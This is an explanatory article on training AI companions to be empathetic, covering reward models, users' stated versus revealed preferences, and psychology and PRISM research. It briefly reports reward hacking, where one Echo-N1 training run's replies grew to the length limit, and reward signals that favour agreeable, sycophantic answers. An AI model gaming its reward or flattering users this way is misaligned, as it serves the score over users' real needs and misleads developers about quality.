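# Training AI companions to be empathetic: why what users say they want can mislead the reward

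## How is an AI companion trained to show empathy?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for company, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Developers start with a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and train it further until its replies read as warm and attentive. Much of this training uses a reward, a score for each reply that makes similar replies more or less likely in future. How the model responds to someone who is upset therefore depends heavily on where the developer gets the score. Users are an obvious source, because they can say what kind of reply they like and the developer can reward the model for providing it.

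In *Echo-N1*, a technical report from the companion developer NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on users' stated preferences. They imagine a user who claims to like highly enthusiastic, emotionally expressive replies but who, under heavy stress, might prefer calm, practical guidance. If the reward depends only on what the user said earlier, an enthusiastic reply will still score well when the user is stressed. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-positive signal, a reward for a reply that did not meet the user's need. They also call it systematic, meaning that the error recurs in similar situations, so collecting more statements of the same sort will not average it out.

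Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that what people say they want from an empathetic reply often differs from what they need at the moment of writing, and that a reward built on such statements alone trains the model towards the wrong replies. The passage opens with "We posit" and neither cites a study of users nor reports any measurement of them. It also combines two claims: that needs shift with recent events, health and mood, and that people lack accurate insight into those needs. The example of the stressed user illustrates only the first. It doesn't rule out that the person could say accurately, on the bad evening, that they want calm and a plan. A developer can repair much of the damage by asking again at the right time if needs merely shift, but this will not help much if people also misread themselves.

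### From text predictor to companion

Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the standard training process. Training starts with a model that can only continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then produces fragments that look like the rest of a web page.

Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect conversations with good replies and train the model to reproduce those replies. The model usually learns only from the assistant's messages and uses the user's messages as context, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of an accompanying course. A companion needs examples of companionship, so Zhang and colleagues combined synthetic dialogues with chats that paired annotators kept up for four or five days.

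Fine-tuning gives the model a reply to copy but doesn't show it which of two decent replies is better, and learning tone is mostly a matter of making that comparison. In one example from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply says they will be fine and should stop overthinking it. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run, and says it's okay to rest. The replies share much of their practical advice but differ in tone. To teach a model the difference, developers show people pairs of replies like these and record which one they pick.

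They then fit a reward model to the picks. This is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each reply a single number. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 in 100 judges should pick the warm reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the recorded picks are as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual pick. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge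 chose the warm reply and 1.31 if the judge chose the blunt one, and the second case changes the scores more.

The gap between two scores thus reflects how often people choose one reply over the other. It doesn't separately measure how much good either reply does. Because a reward model scores each reply within a particular conversation, it can rate enthusiasm high on a user's ordinary day and low on a terrible one. But it can learn to do so only if the choices it is trained on show that difference, and a questionnaire filled in once does not.

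A deeper worry is that a single score for each reply may not capture what people prefer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that developers can safely assume essentially none of the axioms for the preferences they collect. People's preferences change during and after labelling and depend on framing, and a single score has to combine tone, honesty, length and taste. Developers still use the Bradley-Terry model because it works tolerably well as an approximation.

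Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a rule for choosing replies, writes several replies to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high scorers more likely. In simplified form the policy maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Developers need a penalty like this because the reward only approximates quality. If training optimizes the reward hard enough, the policy will produce replies that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparison runs, for example, the replies grew until they hit the length limit.

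Commercial systems mix several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correctness, helpfulness, safety and answers users like. Each reward signal has its own weight, and the choice of weights shapes what kind of companion the training produces.

### Why empathy has no answer key

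A program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and it can run tests on code, without asking anyone how they felt about the result. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, call empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable" because many different replies can be good and there is no single correct one to check against. Zhang and colleagues add that the same reply can strike an avoidant person as overstepping and a more expressive person as natural. Each reader is right about their own reaction, so even a perfect grader would need to know who was going to read the reply.

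Judgements of empathy need not be arbitrary, though experts agree on some aspects more than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations on 21 questions from four evaluation frameworks. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median between experts was 0.58, with a range of 0.11 to 0.84. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), which is easy to identify in the text. They agreed much less (0.29) on one framework's question about whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. Agreement was higher on a differently worded question, about whether the reply would make the person feel understood, so some of the disagreement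 comes from the wording. Ratings by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings matched each other.

However, these judgements all come from someone other than the recipient. Three experts can agree that a reply would comfort someone and all be wrong about the person who received it. *EMPA* (2026), a benchmark for empathetic dialogue, treats the recipient's experience as the proper test. In a small pilot, annotators studied a description of a character until they could answer as that person, then judged whether they would feel understood and supported. This brings the grader closer to the recipient's perspective, although an annotator playing a distressed person is still guessing how that person would feel.

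### Three kinds of empathy

Training an AI companion to show empathy is difficult partly because the word covers several things. Psychologists still have no agreed definition, according to *The validation of a Mandarin version of the Empathy Components Questionnaire*, though most accept a cognitive and an affective component, and more recent work adds motivation. Huang and colleagues use a similar division for AI replies and call the third part proactive empathy.

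- Cognitive empathy is an accurate understanding of the person's state of mind, ideally one that makes the situation clearer to them: "It sounds as if the silence is worse than the deadline, because you can't tell where you stand."
- Affective empathy, in people, means sharing or resonating with another's emotion. In a reply it means recognising the feeling and accepting it: "That's a horrible thing to be lying awake with. Of course you're frightened."
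- Proactive or motivational empathy helps the person regain some control and move forward: "Shall we write two lines to your manager now, so that it's off your mind until morning?"

The middle definition needs care when applied to a machine because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, points out, a model can produce caring language while only predicting text. Kumar and colleagues therefore set aside empathy as a trait and ask how words may make someone feel. In practice, rewards for "affective empathy" also assess the words rather than the trait, since a reward model has only the text to score.

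A user who says they like expressive replies is mostly asking for affective empathy, and Zhang and colleagues suppose that stress would shift that user's need towards practical help. Huang and colleagues describe nearly the opposite order, in which affective empathy comes first in a distressing conversation, understanding matters more once the person begins to describe the underlying conflict, and practical help takes over when they turn to what to do next. Both teams hold that needs change, but at least in their examples they disagree about what a distressed user needs. If Huang and colleagues are right, the user's stated preference for warmth might be a good guide to the first few minutes of a distressing conversation.

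### Where the reward can come from

A developer who wants to reward the right kind of empathy at the right time can draw on several sources, separately or mixed:

- Users state what they like in surveys, direct requests or settings, such as the Warmth menu in OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, whose options of More, Default and Less carry over into new chats.
- Users rate individual replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a signal that OpenAI found can favour agreeable answers.
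- Outside annotators compare replies to somebody else's messages; Huang and colleagues collected three judgements per pair and took the majority vote.
- An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, applies a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.
- A user simulator, a language model that plays a person with a given problem and mood, reacts to each reply, and its simulated emotion becomes the score.
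- Users' behaviour, such as how long they talk or whether they come back, supplies a signal without anyone asking for an opinion.
- Later outcomes, such as whether a person feels less lonely some months on, come closest to what a companion is supposed to be for, but they arrive late and are hard to trace to any one reply.

### Preference, need and well-being

These sources can measure different things. A developer may record both survey answers and return visits as "what users want", but the two can conflict when a user has a stressful evening.

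| Term | What it refers to | On the stressed evening |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | What a user says they like | Months ago they chose more warmth and enthusiasm in the settings |
| Revealed preference | What their ratings, choices or behaviour suggest they like | They give the enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up, or pick a calm one over it |
| Momentary need | The kind of support that would serve them at this point in the conversation | Help with deciding what to tell the manager |
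| Long-term well-being | How their life goes over months and years | A workable job, enough sleep, friends they can call |

In economics, researchers infer people's "revealed preferences" from their immediate, actual choices instead of from what they say they prefer. Economists once treated these preferences as a measure of welfare as well. *Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts how behavioural research made that hard to defend by showing that people's choices change with features of the situation that don't affect how well off they will be. A thumbs-up at midnight is therefore evidence that the user liked the reply at the time, but it doesn't establish whether the reply helped.

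What a user needs in the moment can also differ from what is good for them over time. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between present and future selves over whether a companion should cater to a user's immediate preferences or challenge them where that serves the user in the long run. Soothing someone one night may be what that conversation requires, but doing so every night for a year could leave the person with less reason to call a friend or change jobs.

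*Echo-N1* argues that what users say they prefer can differ from what they need in the moment. Comparing users' statements with their choices is not enough to establish this. A study might find, for instance, that people who ask for enthusiasm later choose calm replies. That would show that their statements are a poor guide to their choices, but not which of the two was closer to what they needed. Someone would have to judge the need independently, such as the user looking back, a clinician or another model, and any of them can get it wrong.

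## Why might people misjudge the emotional support they need?

Psychologists have described several reasons people might misstate the support they need. People may not know what causes their own reactions. They may form a preference only when asked for one, say what they want while calm but need the support while upset, or predict their future feelings badly. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from judgments about things like stockings, gambles and cigarettes, so applying it to emotional support requires a further inference. A few experiments directly studied what happens when upset people receive comfort or are offered another way of seeing the problem.

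### Knowing what you like but not why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

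Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused a reaction, they rely on a theory of what usually causes such reactions instead of finding the cause through introspection. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that no one they strongly disliked had come. In several of the experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same answers as the people who had been in it, which would be odd if participants had private access to the causes.

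One of Nisbett and Wilson's smaller experiments involved reassurance, which is closer to what a companion does. They asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description that promised "no permanent damage", and others read the same description without the promise. The promise made no difference to the predictions, but most of the students who had read it said it had affected them, and most of those said it had made them willing to take more shock. Students who hadn't read it tended to think it would have affected them the same way. A sample of 75 could have missed a small real effect, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear. Still, the students seem to have believed the promise affected them because reassurance is supposed to have an effect.

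People may still be right about whether they feel better, even if they misjudge the cause. For example, a user may accurately report that last night's conversation helped but be wrong that the exclamation marks did it. Unfortunately, developers use settings pages to ask users about exactly such features. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, users will answer based on common beliefs about what a supportive friend sounds like. Those beliefs may well be correct, but developers will learn little from them that they couldn't have guessed.

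There are serious objections, some from Nisbett and Wilson themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of the causes, and shoppers may have been right that something else mattered more. Early critics complained that the paper never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and one reanalysis of a related study found evidence that participants did have access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings case are based on a mistaken view of what we should expect introspection to reveal.

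The most direct challenge to the idea that people don't know what drives their choices comes from experiments in which people chose between homes to rent, or between films, and then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared these reports with the weights a statistical model inferred from each person's choices. The average correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44 on average. Other participants, paid to work out somebody's weights from that person's choices, did clearly worse than the person did. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that outsiders can't see.

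A companion's user may be like the renter when reporting some preferences and like the shopper when reporting others. The renters compared visible attributes and had been told beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson themselves predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. "I want practical advice" may therefore be fairly trustworthy, because advice is easy to spot in a reply and an obvious reason for liking it. Statements about tone or pacing seem less reliable. In the homes and films studies, individual accuracy also ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires predicted it, including those about how much insight people think they have. A developer would probably learn very little by asking users how well they know themselves.

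### Preferences that the question helps to create

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering the question, so different ways of asking produce different preferences. This differs from our assumption so far, that users already have a preference and may misreport it.

His central example comes from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where each chip was worth 25 cents. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average they pay the same:

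(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Gamblers offered a safer bet and one with a big prize chose each about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the one with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the big-prize bet higher.

The usual explanation is that each kind of question draws attention to different features. When people price a gamble, they start from the amount they could win, because that is also a sum of money, and adjust it, usually not far enough. When they choose between options, they give more weight to whichever feature seems most important and gives them the best reason for their choice. The pattern also appears outside gambling. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer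 but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by designing experiments around thirteen possible flaws in the original work, including the possibility that people behave strangely around psychologists, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

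A warmth menu on a companion's settings page draws users' attention to warmth but not to what they would give up for it. The same user might set warmth to its highest level and then, comparing two replies to a message about a lost job, pick the plainer one because it explains what to do about the rent. Neither the setting nor the choice is automatically the user's true preference. Slovic similarly argues that calling one of the bets overpriced does not make the choice correct and the price mistaken.

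This evidence doesn't concern emotional support, and the effect should be weaker for people who know their subject. Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when the options are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has leaned on friends through many bad nights may have a settled view about being told to look on the bright side. A new user trying to imagine what a machine should say after a bereavement probably doesn't, but may still answer with conviction. *People confabulate with high confidence* summarises choice-blindness experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter sometimes hands them the photo of the other one. Many then explain why they preferred the face they had rejected.

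If people form their preferences while answering a question, the way it is designed influences their answer. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who advise patients on treatment help to form their preferences whether they mean to or not, so they should do it consciously and without taking over. A developer who writes a three-option menu is in a similar position, but has less opportunity to notice when a user is confused.

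### Calm people predicting upset ones

People usually visit a settings page when nothing much is wrong. In a calm or "cold" state, people tend to underestimate how much a "hot" state, such as hunger, fear, pain or craving, will change what they want. The economist George Loewenstein, who has studied this error, calls it a hot-cold empathy gap.

*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* tested this with 98 smokers in three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how much they would value smoking during a later session in which they would be craving again. A second group made the same prediction while not craving. A third group, for comparison, made no prediction and attended only a high-craving session. The smokers who predicted while not craving underestimated how much they would value smoking when they were, and those who predicted while craving did not show the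 same error. As smokers, the group that underestimated had presumably felt cravings many times before, but that experience did not prevent the error.

People may misjudge the support they need partly because they misremember how much their past feelings affected them. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to states such as tiredness, whereas rested people underestimated the influence of such states and looked for other causes. This held when people explained their own past behaviour, and the bias was hard to overcome. Asking a companion's users to review a difficult conversation the next morning is therefore less attractive, because by then they may no longer appreciate how much panic shaped what they wanted at midnight.

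*fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* lists similar findings for thirst, embarrassing public performances, social pain and heroin addiction. The studies of embarrassment and social pain are closer to the conversations people have with companions, but they too were about how strongly people will feel or act, not whether people would rather have comfort or a plan.

Evidence from real decisions is more mixed than evidence from the laboratory. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* found that women's preferences before labour did not predict whether they had an epidural, although earlier research had found that they did. Pain, a midwife or a shortage of anaesthetists might change a woman's plan, and the change alone doesn't show which was the cause.

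Helton and Register argue in *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity* that these gaps arise when people project their current state onto another time or another person. If so, the choices users make on a settings page partly reflect their mood at the time. Someone who chooses "enthusiastic" on a cheerful Saturday will underestimate how different they will be on the night of a breakup. People in a hot state also tend to overestimate how stable their current wishes are, so a user who switches everything to "gentle" in the middle of a crisis may find the companion unbearably careful two weeks later.

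The theory doesn't predict which style an upset person will want. It fits both Zhang and colleagues' user, whose preference shifts from enthusiasm to calm guidance under stress, and someone who asks for blunt advice on a good day but wants tenderness on a bad one. The theory also applies to how people judge others. People who aren't in pain underrate other people's pain, which can lead medical staff to undertreat it. A calm annotator judging replies to a distressed stranger could make the same mistake, so replacing the user's calm opinion with the annotator's wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

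### Expecting to feel better after talking

People can misjudge how emotional support will affect them even when they are asked in the right mood. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, and have found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In one study, academics awaiting a tenure decision expected to be unhappier if refused than former colleagues who had been refused actually were. Critics reply that some of the error comes from the questions, because people predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about it.

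This work suggests that users choosing options on a settings page will overestimate how much a feature of the replies will affect them. It doesn't show which features they will misjudge. For that, it is more useful to examine a prediction nearly everybody makes, that talking about a bad experience will bring relief.

*Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) describes a widespread belief that putting emotions into words helps people recover from them. In earlier work by Zech, 90% of people held this belief. But talking about an event reactivates the emotions that went with it, and many studies have found that expressing an emotion does not by itself produce immediate recovery. A user who writes "just let me vent" in the instructions box may therefore be accurately describing what they want to do but overestimating how much it will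 help.

Venting can still be worthwhile, because people also share emotions for other reasons, such as feeling close to someone. A user who wants company at two in the morning hasn't made a mistake if they get it. The forecast is wrong only if the user's aim was to feel less upset about the event.

### Comfort or a new way of seeing it

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) tested whether the benefits of sharing an emotion depend on how the listener responds. Participants watched an upsetting film and then talked about it. Nils and Rimé expected a comforting, empathic response to ease distress for a while, and a response that helped the person see the experience differently to bring recovery. Later writers cite the experiment for a similar distinction, crediting comfort with short-term relief and greater closeness but not with changing how the person sees what happened.

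Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, varied both how participants disclosed a stressful event and what reply they received. Some participants disclosed the event emotionally, and others reinterpreted it as they described it. Each then received a reframing message, a comforting message or no reply, which made six groups.

| How the person told the story | Effect of the reply on distress |
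|---|---|
| Emotionally | Reframing lowered distress compared with comfort or no reply |
| Already reinterpreting the event | No detectable difference between the replies |

The participants liked the comforting messages, but among those who had told their story emotionally, comfort reduced distress no more than silence did. This finding is the closest one here to the problem Zhang and colleagues describe, because it concerns emotional support and people liked replies that didn't reduce their distress. A developer who trained a model on those evaluations would have rewarded the comforting messages anyway.

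The result contradicts Nils and Rimé's expectation that comfort would help at least temporarily, and it may not generalize. It comes from people disclosing a stressful event in an experiment, who may have been far more ready for a new perspective than somebody whose partner left an hour ago. People who share a fresh emotion often don't want to revise their first interpretation of the event. If a companion says "perhaps this is an opportunity" too early, the user may stop replying, even if a new perspective would help them recover.

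The experiment also doesn't fit either of the earlier accounts of distress very well. Huang and colleagues put affective empathy first when a conversation is distressing, but in Batenburg and Das's study the people who had disclosed emotionally were the ones who benefited from reframing. That result seems closer to Zhang and colleagues' account, but they had calm, practical guidance in mind. Helping someone see a missed deadline as survivable is different from helping them write to their manager. Developers therefore can't conclude from these studies that distressed people need advice.

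Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed in 1990 that support works best when it matches the stressor. Broadly, people facing something they can control benefit most from help with solving it, and people facing something they can't control benefit most from emotional support. For example, information helps with a tax return due on Friday but mostly doesn't help with a death in the family. Many problems are a mixture. Someone who has been made redundant can't undo it but still has to pay the rent, and may want to talk about the humiliation first.

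People who support one another online seem to adjust their support to the problem. *When support is needed* examined a forum for people with alcohol use disorder, where a reply could contain several kinds of support. When someone disclosed problems with recovery, 72.5% of replies offered information, compared with 42.7% when they didn't. Messages that expressed only negative emotions drew information in 78.0% of replies and emotional support in 66.1%, so even people in obvious distress usually got both. Replies also varied with how people asked, with emotional support in 78.4% of replies to indirect requests and 57.9% of replies to direct ones. These figures show what other members thought appropriate to offer, but not what the recipients wanted or whether the support helped them.

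If support works best when it matches the problem, a single preference for comfort or advice on a settings page is likely to be wrong at times, even for a person who understands themselves perfectly. They might choose "comfort" because most of their worries are about an ill parent, then get sympathy on the evening when they need to know which form to send to the hospital.

### When asking again would help

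That person is right about themselves in general but is now in a different situation. Someone who expects venting to calm them, when it doesn't, is wrong about themselves. A developer who sees only the settings page and a disappointing conversation can't tell which of these happened. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI users, listing limited self-insight and dependence on context as separate reasons why stated priorities might not match ratings.

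When the situation has changed, the companion can ask, "Do you want to work out what to do, or just talk about it for a bit?" The user can answer in a few seconds. Asking at the time also avoids much of the hot-cold gap, since the user no longer has to imagine being upset. A conditional setting such as "be calmer when I'm stressed" helps if users know their own pattern, but it is weaker because it requires a calm person to make the same prediction that the smokers got wrong.

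Users who are wrong about what helps them will sincerely say they want comfort, both on a calm day and on a bad night, and may even rate a comforting reply highly. To find the mistake, a developer needs evidence beyond the user's opinion, such as whether they are less distressed afterwards. The companion can also correct the mistake without overruling users by telling them that they seemed more settled on nights when they talked through the next step, and letting them decide what to make of it.

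If users construct their preferences only when asked, they need a different kind of help, because there may be no earlier answer to recover or error to correct. Showing them two or three sample replies to a realistic message would give them more to work with than the word "warmth", but the choice of samples would shape what they come to prefer.

A developer who attributes every mismatch to poor self-knowledge will start overriding people who could have said what they needed if asked. But if the developer assumes that changing circumstances explain every mismatch, the companion will keep asking users what they need, including some who can't say and have little patience for the question at that moment.

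An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask the same people what support they want, once on an ordinary day and once while upset, then randomly give them comfort, reframing or practical help and measure their distress afterwards. If the answers given while upset predicted which reply helped and the ordinary-day answers didn't, the problem would mainly be when people were asked. If neither set of answers did, asking more often wouldn't solve the problem. Batenburg and Das varied the replies, and the smoking study varied the state in which people made their predictions, but neither study varied both.

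## How well do stated preferences predict which AI replies people favour?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but in simpler ones, several teams have asked people what they want from an AI and then checked which replies those people rate highly or choose. The stated preferences match the ratings and choices only loosely, and how closely depends on the question. Broad priorities such as accuracy or safety barely predict which of two replies someone will favour, while requests for something visible, such as a shorter answer, predict it slightly better. Whether someone would rather talk to a person or an AI predicts quite well how a conversation with the AI will feel to them, but a five-minute conversation can change that preference.

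All of this evidence compares stated preferences with revealed ones, so it can't show which of the two was closer to what people needed.

### Broad priorities and actual ratings

The most detailed comparison is a reanalysis by Chen and colleagues of PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, willing to present several viewpoints and in tune with their values. They then held a median of six short conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, given by 21 models to 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to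 the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the result.

Nearly everyone wants an AI to be helpful and factual (the averages were 89.6 and 88.7 out of 100), so the raw slider scores don't separate people well. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how much each person valued an attribute relative to the other six. They then tested whether people who put an attribute high on their list also reward it more when they rate answers. In simplified form:

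weight on an attribute = average weight + γ × relative priority

The weight is how many rating points an answer gains by having more of the attribute. If γ is zero, people who rank factual answers first reward them no more than anyone else does. Estimating γ requires a measure of how factual or safe an answer is, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

| Measure of the attribute | Example for "factual and informative" | Average γ |
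|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Twelve features of the text, combined | Length, lists, refusals and so on, weighted by how well they predict readers' impressions | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's answers | 0.85 |

On average, participants who prioritised an attribute favoured models that other participants had found strong on it, but not answers with more of the matching text feature. When Chen and colleagues estimated the third measure on its own, the average γ was 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with impressions of a different attribute, so the result doesn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

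One explanation is that people judge whether an answer is factual by impression, and that impression depends on features not implied by the word "factual". Participants found longer answers more factual, but the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. They found answers with lists more helpful, but similarity to their own question, which was meant to capture helpfulness, made almost no difference. Someone who says they care about factual answers may therefore consistently reward answers that seem factual to them, even though measuring the density of numbers and names won't show it. Another explanation is statistical, since averaging many people's impressions of a model removes a lot of the noise that remains in a measure of one short answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations, and that the comparison of the three measures wasn't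 in their original plan.

Warmth probably poses the same difficulty for a companion's developer, although PRISM's sliders didn't cover it. A user who sets warmth to "More" may well prefer a model that other people call warm, but the developer still has to guess whether "More" means longer replies, more questions, fewer lists or different wording.

### Asking for a shorter answer

Length mattered most to ratings, although the survey never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals gained 5.56 points. The same increase in relevance to the message, the strongest of the features designed to match the sliders, added 3.69 points. Refusals and disclaimers lowered an answer's rating by 2.14 points.

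Some participants did mention length in the comments they could write after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these comments and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and this held when only earlier requests were used to predict later ratings. On a straight-line estimate, a participant who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would get about 6 points less out of extra length, which roughly cancels its average appeal. The relative priorities participants set on the sliders added no detectable information about length.

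Requests for longer or shorter answers have two advantages over a slider. They name something a developer can count, and people make them after reading an answer that was too long or too short. It is unclear from the data which advantage matters more. The search also missed most indirect requests, such as asking for more examples, and about a quarter of its matches were wrong. Requests had no detectable link with the weight on length in the same conversation, where one might expect the strongest link.

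Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer, such as its helpfulness. These ratings correlated strongly with how helpful or factual participants had found the answer, but only weakly with its measured features. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's findings about shoppers fairly well.

### What personal information adds to a prediction

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps to pick the right reply for a particular person. They predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation the prediction model hadn't seen. A model of what people like in general got 65.8% of pairs right. The researchers then added different kinds of personal information.

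- The sliders changed accuracy by −0.23 percentage points when linked to text features and by 0.02 when linked to other people's impressions.
- Demographic details and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55 points.
- Comments from the participant's other conversations raised it by 0.13 points, the largest gain from any personal source, which the participant's taste for particular models equalled with more uncertainty.
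- A better general model, with no personal information at all, raised it by 1.11 points.

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The better general model gained one in about 90.

People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's tastes. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's tastes separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A companion that talks to someone every evening for a year would collect far more evidence, so the tiny gain in PRISM may be due more to short histories than to how much people have in common.

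The setting also differs from companionship because the participants were paid crowdworkers rating brief answers from 2023 models, and they weren't returning to a companion they knew. The closest evidence on style comes from fiction. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 60 readers described their tastes and then chose between 100 pairs of short creative texts. The readers' descriptions were again of limited use in modelling their choices.

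### The same people two years later

Stated preferences predict weakly, but going out of date is a poor explanation, because people's general wishes for how an AI should behave hardly changed in two years. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the PRISM participants in 2025. Each had written a few sentences in 2023 about how an AI should behave. When shown their own words again, 92% agreed that these still described what they wanted, even though the share who used AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Under half edited the text, and most edits were small.

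The participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. Another was trained further on the 2023 ratings of PRISM participants as a group, and a third was also trained on each participant's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions included a description of the participant. This description contained only demographic details for some people, while for others it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

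| Model | How often participants preferred its first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on group and individual ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on group ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

The model given a description of the participant did worse than the one given no information about them. Stated preferences don't explain the whole gap. Many descriptions contained no preferences, and the model that received the descriptions wrote the shortest replies, which accounts for much of the difference. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and fairly simple instructions, and they expect the method to work better with stronger ones. Still, commercial settings pages work in much the same way, by adding text about the user to the model's instructions.

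After full conversations, models trained on an individual's ratings scored only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained on everyone's. This agrees with the reanalysis of PRISM, where improving the model of people in general helped more than adding any personal detail. The trained models' advantage was no smaller in the one conversation of the four that was about the participant's emotional wellbeing, a subject missing from the training data.

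*PRISM-X* also indicates how well any prediction could do. Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in the same sitting, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o role-played a participant using their profile and actual conversations, it picked the right favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The model that participants turned to first, or wrote to most, was their explicit favourite in only about 30 to 39% of cases. Stated preferences may therefore predict badly partly because the favourite itself depends on how it is measured.

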